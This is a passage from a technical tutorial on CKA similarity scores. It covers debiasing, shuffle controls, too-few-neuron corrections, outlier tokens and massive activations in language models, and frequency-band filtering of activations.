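The first term multiplies the two tables cell by cell and adds up the products, as before, but without the self-similarities. The second multiplies the grand total of one table by the grand total of the other. The third multiplies each input's row total in K̃ by its row total in L̃ and adds up the results. The second and third terms do the centering. Because the formula divides by N − 3, the estimate needs at least four inputs. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in all three places where HSIC appears in the CKA formula.

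For the slow and fast features, the three terms are −4, 8/3 and −4. Their sum is −16/3, and dividing by N(N − 3) = 4 gives −4/3. The same calculation for each feature with itself gives 8/3. The debiased score is therefore −0.5, while the biased score is 0.

Debiased CKA runs from −1 to 1. A negative score means that the two tables agree less than they would on average after shuffling, not that they are negatively correlated. With four tokens, two unrelated features have a squared correlation of 1/3 on average, so a squared correlation of 0 is lower than chance. Over the three possible splits, the debiased scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which average to 0.

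Shi and colleagues prove that this average is 0 whatever the two matrices contain, and that the standard deviation over all shuffles is √(2/(N(N − 3))). This is 0.71 for four inputs, 0.014 for 100 and 0.002 for 720. Chance could therefore easily produce a debiased score of 0.02 from 100 tokens, but would be unlikely to produce the same score from 720 inputs.

Song and colleagues prove only that their estimator of HSIC is unbiased. CKA is a ratio of such estimates, and a ratio can be biased even if each part is not. Their theorem also assumes independent inputs. Tokens from one text are not independent, and leaving out the diagonal may not remove the bias when neighboring tokens are alike. Debiasing also doesn't correct for measuring only some of a system's features, as *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) points out in reply to Murphy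 and colleagues.

### Brain recordings against vision networks

Murphy and colleagues then used two kinds of data from THINGS, a public collection of brain recordings from people looking at photographs of objects. The first was functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, for three people and 720 images. The second was magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. They used MEG data for three people and 1,854 images, from 39 sensors at the back of the head, near the visual areas.

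They compared the recordings with the layers of two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, which has blocks modeled on successive stages of the visual system. Each comparison had three versions. In the first, they paired each brain response with the network's response to the same image. In the second, they shuffled the brain responses so the pairs no longer matched. In the third, they replaced the recordings with a matrix of random numbers of the same size.

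| Data compared with the networks | Biased CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, matching images | slightly above shuffled | small but positive |
| fMRI, shuffled | nearly as high as matching | 0 |
| MEG, matching images | same as shuffled | about 0 |
| MEG, shuffled | same as matching | 0 |
| Random numbers | high | 0 |

Most of the biased CKA score between each network and the brain recordings did not depend on which image a person was looking at, since shuffled recordings gave almost the same curves. Without that comparison, the scores would have suggested that both networks process images somewhat as the brain does, and more so with each layer. Only the fMRI data showed a real relationship, and it was weak.

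The debiased scores were small, but early visual areas were most similar to early layers and later areas to later layers, as earlier studies using other methods had found. Murphy and colleagues also shuffled only some of the images. The score between V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and early layers of ResNet18 fell gradually as they shuffled more of them. Shuffling made no difference for another area, the left PPA, which had shown no relationship before shuffling.

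The MEG result doesn't rule out a relationship between the networks and the brain. Murphy and colleagues cleaned the data in one way, and they expect that less noisy recordings would make a relationship easier to detect. Debiasing removes the false part of a score, but it can't recover a signal hidden by noise.

Differences in size between brain areas can also distort comparisons. V1 had 997 voxels on average and the left fusiform face area only 112. By the formula from Shi and colleagues, a random matrix the size of V1 would have about twice the biased score of one the size of the face area, whichever layer it was compared with. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that the network resembles V1 more. Longer MEG recordings also raise the biased score, because at 200 readings a second, every extra 5 milliseconds adds 39 columns.

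Murphy and colleagues were puzzled that biased CKA gave different scores for shuffled recordings and random numbers, even when the random numbers matched each voxel's mean and standard deviation. They suggested that biased CKA partly responds to a general pattern typical of brain data. Effective dimension offers a simpler explanation that requires no special sensitivity to brain data. Shuffling whole rows preserves the correlations between voxels, and therefore the effective dimension, whereas drawing each voxel's values independently destroys those correlations and raises the effective dimension.

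### Noise that raises the score

The same bias turned up in a recent study of language models. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 images and asked it to imagine each scene. They compared its activations with those of DINOv2, an image model that was given the images themselves. Debiased CKA was 0.41 when they averaged the activations over all 128 tokens of the reply, and 0.29 for the best single token.

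To test whether averaging raises the score merely by smoothing out random variation, they added random noise to the averaged activations 100 times and computed the score each time. Biased CKA went up, although noise can only obscure what the two models have in common. It also went up when they shuffled the pairs of captions and images. Noise that is equally strong in all directions adds variance to directions that had little, which raises the effective dimension and therefore the biased score. Adding noise did not raise debiased CKA. With the correct pairs, the clean average scored higher than the noisy versions, and this advantage disappeared with shuffled pairs.

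This case is harder to spot than the random matrices. The numbers of inputs and features stayed the same throughout, so a reader could not have told from the size of the data that one biased score was more inflated than another.

### Using shuffled rows as a control

Murphy and colleagues recommend reporting scores for shuffled and random data alongside those for the real data, and some researchers now do this routinely. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), for example, reports a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 for a "Murphy shuffled-pair control" with 25,000 inputs.

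*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* turns the control into a correction that works for any similarity measure with a known maximum. One shuffles the rows of one matrix at least 200 times and computes the score each time. The threshold τ is the 95th percentile of these scores and the real one taken together. A real score s at or below τ becomes 0, and a higher one becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

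so that a perfect score is still 1. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2. In tests with 1,024 inputs, the corrected version of biased CKA came close to debiased CKA. The computation is cheap, because shuffling the inputs only reorders the rows and columns of a kernel matrix that one has already computed. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card.

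Like debiasing, this correction assumes that the inputs are interchangeable if there is no relationship. When the inputs come in groups, such as several photographs of the same object, one has to shuffle within groups or move whole groups together. Otherwise the shuffled data lose structure that the real data have, and the threshold may be too low.

The correction can also mislead when researchers apply it to the highest of many scores. Comparisons of two models often report only the highest score over all pairs of layers, which inflates the result further. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* therefore recommends finding the highest score again after each shuffle and basing the threshold on those highest scores. The drop in the correlation between language models' capability and their linear CKA scores with image models was calculated from scores corrected this way.

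Shi and colleagues show that the procedure itself can produce such a drop. The highest real score may come from one pair of layers, while the threshold depends mostly on the pair with the largest effective dimensions. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.2, and a larger one has 0.5 and 0.4. The corrected scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so the smaller model now scores higher. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correlation between size and score went from 0.68 to −0.85 after correction. In the Pythia family it barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When they instead corrected the scores at a fixed layer, either halfway through the model or at the end, larger models still tended to score higher in all four families. Two of the families had only three sizes each, which is too few to establish a trend.

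The two groups also disagree about debiased CKA, which should need little correction. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. Shi and colleagues found changes of no more than 0.06, but they looked at model size within each family, while the first result covers models from several families at once. The results also depend on how the activations are prepared. In one test, Shi and colleagues subtracted the average CKA over shuffles from the measured CKA. Halfway through the BLOOMZ models, the correlation between this difference and model size was 0.70 when they clipped extreme values before scaling every vector to length 1, and −1.00 when they only scaled.

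## Recorded neurons: low scores from too few features

Debiased CKA corrects for having too few inputs, but it can still give a low score to two representations that match perfectly if too few neurons are recorded. Brain researchers usually have this problem because their electrodes reach only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar, Chung and Lee calculate how much the missing neurons lower the score and propose a correction.

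Murphy and colleagues couldn't have detected this problem with the random matrices they used. Recording too few neurons multiplies the true score by a number below 1, but the true score of two unrelated matrices is 0, so it stays 0.

### Why missing neurons lower the score

With dot products, the numerator and denominator of CKA both come from squared covariances between pairs of neurons. If the two recordings come from different animals, every pair in the numerator consists of two different neurons. In the denominator, some pairs consist of a neuron and itself, which match perfectly. In a small recording these make up a large share of all pairs, so the denominator is too large and the score too low. (An input's similarity to itself goes into the numerator too, which is why having too few inputs raises the score instead.)

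To calculate the loss, assume that there are plenty of inputs and that every neuron has a variance of 1. Two different neurons then have an average squared correlation of 1/γ, where γ is the effective dimension of the whole population. In a recording of Q neurons, one pair in Q is a neuron with itself, so the average over all pairs is

1/Q + (1 − 1/Q)/γ = (1/γ) · (1 + (γ − 1)/Q).

The last factor is the error. CKA has one such term for each side under the square root, so the expected debiased score is about the true score times

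1 / √((1 + (γₐ − 1)/Qₐ)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b)).

When 200 neurons are recorded from each of two identical representations with an effective dimension of 300, both factors under the root are 2.495, so the score is 1/2.495, or 0.40. The table gives the expected score of identical representations for other numbers of neurons.

| Neurons recorded on each side | Effective dimension 30 | Effective dimension 300 |
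|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

To get nine tenths of the true score, one needs about nine times as many neurons on each side as there are effective dimensions.

The same effect can be checked by hand with the slow and fast features from the four-token example. Suppose half the neurons in a population follow the slow pattern and half the fast one, and a long text repeats the four tokens so many times that the number of inputs doesn't matter. Two researchers each record one neuron. The score is 1 if both neurons follow the same pattern and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5 even though both researchers sampled the same population. The formula also gives 0.5 for γ = 2 and Q = 1.

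The score drops further if some neurons vary much more than others. Suppose half the neurons in each population are silent and the rest are equally active, while the effective dimension is still 300. Only about 100 of 200 recorded neurons contribute to the score, which falls from 0.40 to 0.25 for two identical representations.

### A test with a known answer

Chun, Canatar, Chung and Lee checked the formula on artificial neurons. Each input was a list of 300 random numbers, and each neuron computed a random weighted sum of them. The weights in both populations came from the same distribution, so the true score was 1 and the effective dimension was 300. The researchers then varied the number of inputs, the number of neurons and the dimension in turn. Debiased CKA fell below 1 as the formula predicts, while their corrected estimator stayed close to 1 even with few neurons.

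Debiasing for inputs alone can move a score further from the truth. With 200 inputs and 200 neurons on each side, and a true score of 1, the general formula gives about 0.62 for plain CKA and 0.40 for debiased CKA. Plain CKA is closer only because the upward error from having few inputs partly cancels the downward error from having few neurons.

### Monkey areas V1, V4 and IT

They then used recordings from two monkeys that had looked at photographs from the THINGS collection. The monkeys had 1,046 and 960 electrodes in the visual areas V1, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex (IT). V1 responds to simple visual patterns, while V4 and IT, which come later in processing, also respond to what an image shows. Each electrode counts as one feature, although it picks up the activity of several nearby neurons.

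The first comparison was between two separate sets of electrodes from the same area of the same monkey, which should have a true score of 1 on average. Plain and debiased CKA both gave scores well below 1 that depended strongly on the number of electrodes. The two scores barely differed, because with 2,000 images there was little bias from the inputs to remove. The corrected score was close to 1 even for small sets of electrodes.

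The corrected score between the two monkeys was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. These scores are a useful standard for artificial networks, since we can hardly expect a network to resemble a monkey's brain more than another monkey's brain does. The best-matching layers of ResNet18 and CORnet-S scored higher with V1 than with IT, but the score between the monkeys was also lower in IT, by a similar factor. Relative to the scores between monkeys, the networks came about equally close to all three areas, so their low IT scores alone don't show that they are poor models of later visual areas.

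The uncorrected scores couldn't have shown this, because the error differed between areas. It was small for V1 but large for V4 and IT, where the plain and debiased scores were still rising when the researchers used every available electrode.

In another comparison, the missing correction changed the conclusion. The researchers asked whether a brain area arranges its responses to one category of objects differently from its responses to another. They transposed the data tables, making the electrodes the rows and the images of each category the columns. A low score would mean that the arrangements differ. Debiased CKA gave low scores even in V1, which would suggest that this early area already separates kinds of objects. The corrected scores in V1 were near 1 for every pair of categories. Pairs of natural objects became more distinct from V1 to IT, while some pairs of artificial objects still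 scored near 1 in IT.

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* describes the same loss in terms of eigenvectors. It shows that with few neurons, the directions of greatest variance in a recording are still close to those of the whole population, but the directions with less variance get mixed together. This can reverse a ranking of models. In a constructed example with 200 inputs, the model that was truly more similar to the brain by SVCCA came second when only 30 neurons were available, because it matched the brain along directions with less variance. Debiased CKA should be less prone to this when all the models are compared with the same recording, since the recording's error multiplies all their scores by the same factor.

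### Leaving out each neuron's match with itself

The corrected estimator extends the idea behind debiasing by also leaving out each neuron's match with itself. For the denominator, it averages the debiased HSIC over all pairs of different neurons within a recording. The numerator needs this correction only if the two recordings contain the same neurons, as when one compares two viewings of the same images.

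The correction adds little computation. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that one can compute the debiased HSIC as usual and then subtract the contribution from pairing each neuron with itself. That contribution depends only on the sums of the neuron's values and of their second, third and fourth powers, so the added work is proportional to the number of inputs times the number of neurons. The correction can't be computed from a kernel matrix alone because it requires each neuron's values.

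A more serious problem is that the corrected score can be unstable. In the population of slow and fast neurons, suppose one researcher records two slow neurons and a fast one, and the other records three slow ones. The uncorrected score is 0.89 and the corrected one is 1.15, which is above the maximum for a true score. If a researcher records only one slow neuron and one fast one, the two neurons have a correlation of 0, so the corrected denominator is 0 and the score is undefined.

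The corrected score is still slightly biased because it is a ratio of estimates. Averaging the HSIC values over many independent recordings before dividing reduces this bias in proportion to the number of recordings. In the tests on artificial neurons, this averaging made almost no difference except with very few neurons, so the remaining bias is usually minor.

Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator can remove this bias entirely, using an example much like the slow and fast neurons. Suppose one population is entirely slow, and a share p of the other is slow and the rest fast. The true score is p/√(p² + (1 − p)²). The number of slow neurons in a sample follows a binomial distribution, so whatever formula a researcher applies to the sample, its average over all possible samples is a polynomial in p. The true score isn't a polynomial in p, so the average can't equal it for every p.

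When neurons share noise, leaving out each neuron's match with itself doesn't remove all of the bias. Xiong and colleagues show how to remove the rest from HSIC by using two showings of every image, but many large collections of recordings have only one. They also advise recording about as many neurons as images, since adding images alone eventually stops reducing the error. This advice comes from their analysis of a related measure, the distance between the two centered kernel matrices, which has an unbiased estimate.

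It may seem simpler to estimate the effective dimension and divide the debiased score by the factor in the formula. But the plain estimate of effective dimension is itself too low in small samples. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, give the approximation

1/γ_plain ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ,

where P is the number of inputs. With 2,000 inputs, 200 neurons and a true effective dimension of 300, the plain estimate is about 113. Using it to correct the score of 0.40 would give only 0.63 instead of 1.

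### Comparing groups of learned features

The same arithmetic can distort comparisons between groups of features from an SAE. Researchers sometimes sort a dictionary's features by how quickly they change along the text, then compare a slow group and a fast group with the same activations. Suppose that one group has 8,192 features and the other has 164, that both have γ = 300, and that both truly agree with the activations equally well. The activations are the same in both comparisons, so their factor cancels. The remaining factors are

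1/√(1 + 299/8,192) = 0.98 and 1/√(1 + 299/164) = 0.60.

The larger group scores about 1.65 times as high as the smaller one. If both had a true score of 0.5, their measured scores would be 0.49 and 0.30, and a researcher could easily mistake the gap for a difference in what the features represent.

However, this calculation treats each group as a random sample from a much larger population, which is reasonable for neurons recorded with an electrode but doubtful for features picked from a dictionary. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte show that measured distances between activity patterns faithfully reflect the whole population if the recorded neurons are a random sample. *Contravariance Theory* makes a similar point about CKA. As a random sample of units grows, its CKA score approaches that of the complete representation, but a biased sample's score approaches that of a differently weighted representation.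 Features chosen for being slow are a biased sample, and correcting for their number doesn't remove that bias.

There may be no larger population of features to estimate. An analyst can read every feature in the dictionary, and if the question is how well these 164 features match the activations, the debiased score needs no correction for missing ones. The assumed γ of 300 would have to describe a larger set of similar features that the SAE never learned, because the effective dimension of 164 features is at most 164. When Chun and colleagues measured the effective dimension of activations in Llama 3, a language model, correcting for the limited number of sentences made a clear difference. Correcting for the number of features made almost none, as they had expected, because they had all 4,096 of the layer's features.

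A simpler check is to draw 164 features at random from the larger group, to match the size of the smaller one, compute their debiased score with the activations, and repeat this many times. The features are then a random sample, and there is no need to estimate an effective dimension. In the example, the random subsets would average about 0.30, the same as the smaller group, so group size would explain the whole gap. If the smaller group scored well outside the range of the random subsets, size alone couldn't explain the difference.

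Even when the groups are the same size, a few SAE features may determine a subset's score, because features can differ greatly in how often and how strongly they are active. If the scores vary widely between random subsets, the analyst can draw subsets that also match the smaller group in how much their features' activations vary.

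## When a few tokens decide the score

A few inputs can decide a CKA score, just as a few features can. If one input's values are ten times as large as the others' in both representations, its similarity to itself is a hundred times as large in both kernel matrices. CKA multiplies the matrices cell by cell, so the cell for that input's similarity to itself gets ten thousand times the weight of an ordinary input's. Davari, Horoi and colleagues worked out how far the score can fall when some inputs move and the rest stay fixed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022).

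### Moving some of the inputs

Take a centered representation X and make a copy. In the copy, a share ρ of the inputs stays in place and all the others move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the linear CKA score between X and its copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖m‖² / s²) · √d,

where m is the mean of the inputs that stayed, s² is the average squared length of all inputs in X, and d is the effective dimension of X.

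The formula holds because, once c is very large, the gap between the two groups is much larger than every other difference in the copy. The copy's centered kernel matrix becomes that of a single feature, with one value for the inputs that moved and another for those that stayed, so the limit is the score of X with this feature. The direction of the move doesn't affect the limit. In the four-token code with a slow and a fast column, for example, moving tokens 1 and 2 far away leaves a copy that separates only the two topics. The formula gives 0.71, which is the code's score with the slow feature.

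For a single outlier, the first factor is 1/(n − 1), because after centering, moving one input away from the others is the same as moving the others away from it. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and an outlier that started at average length, the limit is 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs haven't moved.

Davari and colleagues first tested this on 20,000 artificial points, half from each of two neighboring cubes in 1,000 dimensions. They moved one cube away without changing the arrangement of points within either cube. Linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2 (the formula gives a limit of 0.11), and so did RBF CKA with a wide bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 0.2, the RBF score didn't change, because at that bandwidth it depends only on close neighbors.

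They then used a nine-layer image classifier and 10,000 of its training images. In the last layer before the output, they moved the activations for all images of one class in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes. The score dropped to about 0, although the same linear classifier sorted more than 90 percent of the images correctly both before and after the move. Moving the activations for a single image also lowered the score, but only when they were moved much farther.

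In a third experiment, they retrained a network to produce whatever CKA scores they chose between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. The original network classified 85.9 percent of test images correctly, compared with 85.5 percent after they raised the scores between all layers and 85.4 percent after they lowered them. They also made the chart of scores look like a Christmas tree. In the network with raised scores, training had moved a group of images from one class far away from the rest, though this was not part of the objective. A vision transformer lost more accuracy when they lowered its scores, from 88.7 to 85.2 percent.

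So two networks can be equally accurate and have very different CKA scores. Whether that is a fault depends on what CKA is being used to find out. The moved inputs do have different activations, and the move is harmless only if later layers ignore its direction. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, and that some of these moves may be rare in practice. Lu and colleagues still describe CKA as often preferred for its robustness.

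### Blocks of similar layers

Such outliers occur naturally in large image classifiers. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reported that in very wide or very deep networks, long runs of consecutive layers had high linear CKA scores with one another. These scores formed a bright block on a chart of all pairs of layers and suggested that many of the layers were redundant.

The same three researchers later found the cause by looking at where each image lay along the direction of greatest variance (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*). Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median, and they were the same images throughout the block. These images all had blue backgrounds in one network, but white backgrounds in another copy trained from different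 starting weights. A plain blue picture activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did.

Leaving out the most extreme 10 percent of images removed the block in all three copies of a 164-layer network, and in one copy 1 percent was enough. The similarity between layers in a block came mostly from a shared response to background color. When Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on any direction that held more than 20 percent of a layer's variance, the blocks disappeared and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

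These scores came from the debiased estimate of HSIC, so debiasing didn't prevent the problem. Other kernels didn't either, although the linear kernel gave the strongest blocks.

### The first token of a text

In language models, the outlier is usually the first token. Researchers call its extreme values massive activations. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that the length of the first token's activation vector jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the six models measured, typically within the first few layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the jump happens at a single layer, between layers 2 and 7 in each of the ten models listed.

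The large values then persist through most of the network, because each layer adds its output to what is already there. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that they last from layer 2 to layer 31 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, and from layer 7 to the last two of 36 layers in Qwen3 8B, where later layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) shows different patterns in other models, with the values rising in several steps in Falcon-2-11B and spiking at the last layer in Gemma-7B. An analyst therefore has to check the layer in question.

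Almost any token produces the large values when it comes first. Sun and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text, and more than 98 percent of them produced the large values in each of seven models. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same transformation to it in every text. Some periods and line breaks also attend mainly to themselves and end up with similar values.

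Massive activations aren't inevitable, although Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) still describe them as pervasive in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, adding a second normalization step to each block cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520, and the model predicted text slightly better.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one very long vector puts most of a layer's total squared activation in a single direction. If the first token's squared length is c times the sum of all the others', that direction holds at least c/(c + 1) of the total. In a text of 1,000 tokens whose first token is 100 times as long as each of the others, this is at least 91 percent. They measured this concentration, not CKA, but since CKA weights directions by their eigenvalues, two layers that both have such a long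 first token should get a high score almost regardless of the other 999 tokens.

### Two unrelated features with the same spike

Suppose two features are uncorrelated across 99 tokens, where each is 1 or −1 with a mean of about zero, and both are 30 on the one remaining token. After centering, their dot product is about 891 and each has a squared length of about 990. Their correlation is 0.9, so their CKA score is 0.81, compared with about 0 without the last token.

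For a spike of size a in a text of n tokens, the score is (a²/(n + a²))²:

| Size of the spike | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Using longer texts helps, but adding more texts doesn't, because each text has its own first token. A hundred texts of 100 tokens give the same 0.81 as a single text of that length.

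A spike can also hide a real match. If two features are identical on 99 tokens, but on the remaining token one is 30 and the other is 0, their score is only 0.10. This could easily happen when an SAE fails to reconstruct the first token, or when someone sets that token's SAE code to zero but leaves the activations unchanged.

### Why a spike is both slow and fast

One might hope that splitting the activations into a slow and a fast part would confine the spike to the fast part, since it lasts for only one token. But a single spike contains every frequency in equal measure. The four-token sequence (1, 0, 0, 0), for example, is the sum of

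- (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which never changes,
- (½, 0, −½, 0), which completes one cycle in four tokens, and
- (¼, −¼, ¼, −¼), which flips at every token.

The waves add up at the first token and cancel at the others. (The middle wave is larger because it stands for two of the four terms in the Fourier transform.)

In a text of 1,000 tokens, a spike of 1,000 at one token has a squared length of a million. If the slow part keeps the lowest tenth of the frequencies, it contains about 100,000 of this. A topic feature with values of 1 and −1 has a squared length of 1,000, so even if all of it is in the slow part, the spike's squared length there is still a hundred times as large.

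Filtering also spreads the spike to neighboring tokens. With a sharp cutoff, the slow part is about 100 at the first token and, five tokens later, still about 64. The last few tokens are affected too, because the Fourier transform treats the text as a loop. Dropping the first token therefore fully removes the spike only if it is done before filtering.

The spike affects the two comparisons unequally. A feature that is active only on the first token would score about 0.1 with the slow part of the spike and 0.9 with the fast part, because those are the shares of the frequencies that each part contains. An analyst could mistake this feature for one that follows the current word.

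### What each remedy discards

The table compares several remedies on the two unrelated features, first with the spike on the first token only, then with a second spike of 30 added on a period later in the text. The correct score is about 0 in every case.

| Treatment | First token only | First token and a period |
|---|---|---|
| Biased CKA | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Biased CKA without the first token | 0.00 | 0.81 |
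| Biased CKA, every token scaled to length 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Biased CKA without the two largest tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The debiasing that Murphy and colleagues recommend works for one spike because it leaves out the cell that compares the spike with itself. With two spikes, it keeps the cells that compare them with each other, and these are just as large as the ones it leaves out. Pooling two texts has the same effect as adding the period.

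Dropping the first token of every text loses almost nothing useful for comparing topics or words, because that token's activations are nearly the same whatever the text. But periods and line breaks with large activation values remain.

Scaling every token to length 1 deals with all the spikes at once. It also brings the activations closer to what the next step receives, because most current language models rescale each token in much the same way before every attention and feed-forward step. However, scaling also discards the size of every ordinary token's activations, which the analyst may want to include in the comparison.

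Scaling also doesn't change the direction of the spikes. Sun and colleagues found that spike tokens point in almost exactly the same direction, so they form a tight group after scaling. This hardly affects the score if one token in a thousand has a spike, but if 50 did, two otherwise unrelated layers with an effective dimension of 100 would still have a debiased score of about 0.2. Nguyen and colleagues saw such groups among their images when they used the cosine kernel, which scales in the same way.

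With a cosine kernel, the order of the steps also matters. Subtracting each feature's mean before taking cosines protects against offsets, but it can let the spike affect the score again. A value of 1,000 on one token in a hundred raises the mean of its column to 10. After subtraction, every ordinary token has a value of about −10 in that column. If the ordinary tokens originally had length 1, this value outweighs their other features, so they all point in nearly the same direction, opposite to the token with the spike. Two unrelated representations would then score above 0.9. Dropping the largest tokens before computing the means avoids this.

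Reporting the score with and without the largest tokens keeps all the information, but it requires choosing how many to leave out. The experiments on image classifiers, where leaving out 1 percent was enough for one network, suggest trying several cutoffs. The same tokens must be removed from both representations, including any that are large in only one. Removing the same number of random tokens provides a baseline, and reading the largest tokens shows whether they are first tokens and periods or words that matter to the comparison.

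## Splitting activations by frequency

CKA ignores token order, as the four-token example showed, so the score doesn't reflect how quickly either representation changes along the text or how one state leads to the next.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where this matters. Recurrent networks read an input step by step and carry a state forward. For each of three tasks, the researchers trained 2,880 of them, with four architectures, two activation functions and a range of sizes and settings. In one task, a network had to remember the last signal on each of three inputs. A typical network had eight stable states, one for each combination of remembered signals, and unstable states between them that steered it from one to another. The map of these states and the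 transitions between them was very similar across architectures, but both CKA and SVCCA still grouped the networks by architecture.

The CKA scores weren't wrong, because the architectures did arrange their states differently in space. But someone who had only the scores could easily have concluded that the networks solved the task in different ways. (The dynamics didn't always match so well. In a task that required adding up a noisy signal, the arrangement of resting states varied with the activation function.)

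Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares dynamics directly. It fits a linear rule to each system that predicts the next state, then checks whether a rotation can turn one rule into the other. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that this method can judge different systems to be similar and equivalent systems to be different, and proposes a version that accepts only matches arising from a relabeling of states.

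To study timescales with CKA, researchers must first filter the activations to keep only the slow or only the fast changes, then compute CKA on the filtered matrices.

### Frequency and period

A neuron's values along a text form a sequence, like the samples of a sound recording. Any sequence of N values is a weighted sum of N cosine waves, some slow and some fast. A wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes per token, and its period is the number of tokens per cycle. A feature that is high throughout one 20-token sentence and low throughout the next has a period of 40 tokens.

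The shortest possible period is two tokens, with the value going up at one token and down at the next. This is the Nyquist limit. A wave with a full cycle per token would look constant because it would have the same value at every token. A wave with three cycles in four tokens would have the values 1, 0, −1, 0, the same as a wave with one cycle in four tokens.

The discrete cosine transform finds the weight of each wave by taking its dot product with the sequence:

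f(k) = Σₙ x(n) cos(πk(n + ½)/N), for k = 0, 1, ..., N − 1,

where n runs from 0 to N − 1. The wave with index k completes k/2 cycles over the text, so its period is 2N/k tokens. At index 0 the wave is constant. To filter the sequence, one sets the weights outside the chosen band to zero and reverses the transform. The result is a new sequence of the same length. Doing this for every neuron gives a filtered matrix with the same rows and columns as the original.

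### Topics and parts of speech in BERT

Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, applied this method to the 768 neurons in BERT's last layer. They divided the frequencies into five bands and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each band's filtered activations. Depending on the task, the probe labeled each token with its part of speech, the kind of utterance it belonged to (an apology, for example), or the topic of the whole document (one of 20 internet newsgroups).

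*Spectral Probing* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) later repeated the part-of-speech and topic tasks. The table shows its accuracies and the periods calculated from the formula for a 512-token text.

| Band | Intended scale | Index | Period in tokens | Part of speech (%) | Topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | word | 130–511 | 2–8 | 90.6 | 5.6 |
| Mid-high | clause | 34–129 | 8–30 | 48.6 | 5.6 |
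| Mid | sentence | 9–33 | 31–114 | 26.2 | 5.6 |
| Mid-low | paragraph | 2–8 | 128–512 | 21.8 | 18.4 |
| Low | document | 0–1 | 1,024 or constant | 21.9 | 71.2 |
| Unfiltered | | all | all | 95.8 | 41.3 |

Tamkin and colleagues list periods about a quarter as long as the formula gives, because they count 16 cycles for index 8 instead of four. Their high band would then have periods of one to two tokens, which are shorter than the Nyquist limit allows. The mistake doesn't affect the accuracies, but the bands' actual periods are longer than the published ones.

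Tamkin and colleagues found that the probe predicted parts of speech best from the high band, kinds of utterance best from the middle band, and topics best from the low band. For kinds of utterance, the middle band worked about as well as the unfiltered activations. For topics, the probe did almost no better on the three fastest bands than guessing, which would be right about 5 percent of the time with 20 topics.

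Removing nearly all the frequencies raised topic accuracy from 41.3 to 71.2 percent because the filter pools evidence from hundreds of tokens. Without a filter, the probe predicts the topic from one token's activations, even if the token is "the". In the low band, each token has the average activations of the whole text plus one slow half-wave. The result shows that the average identifies the topic well, but not that BERT represents the topic this clearly at every token.

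The same pooling affects language models that read from left to right. In a filtered matrix, the slow part at token 10 depends partly on the activations at token 900, a token the model hadn't read when it processed token 10. A high score with the slow part therefore doesn't show that the information was available to the model at that point in the text.

Tamkin and colleagues also built the filters into BERT. They divided the last layer's neurons into five groups, restricted each group to one frequency band, and trained the model further. Compared with a copy of BERT that had the same extra training, the filtered model was more accurate on topics (51.0 percent versus 32.2) and utterances (54.0 versus 47.1), but less accurate on parts of speech (94.4 versus 95.9). The low-band group reached 45.1 percent on topics but only 16.8 on parts of speech, while the high-band group reached 5.3 and 84.1.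 The filtered model was also better at predicting words in the middle of a 100-token gap, where it could use only distant text.

### Learned filters

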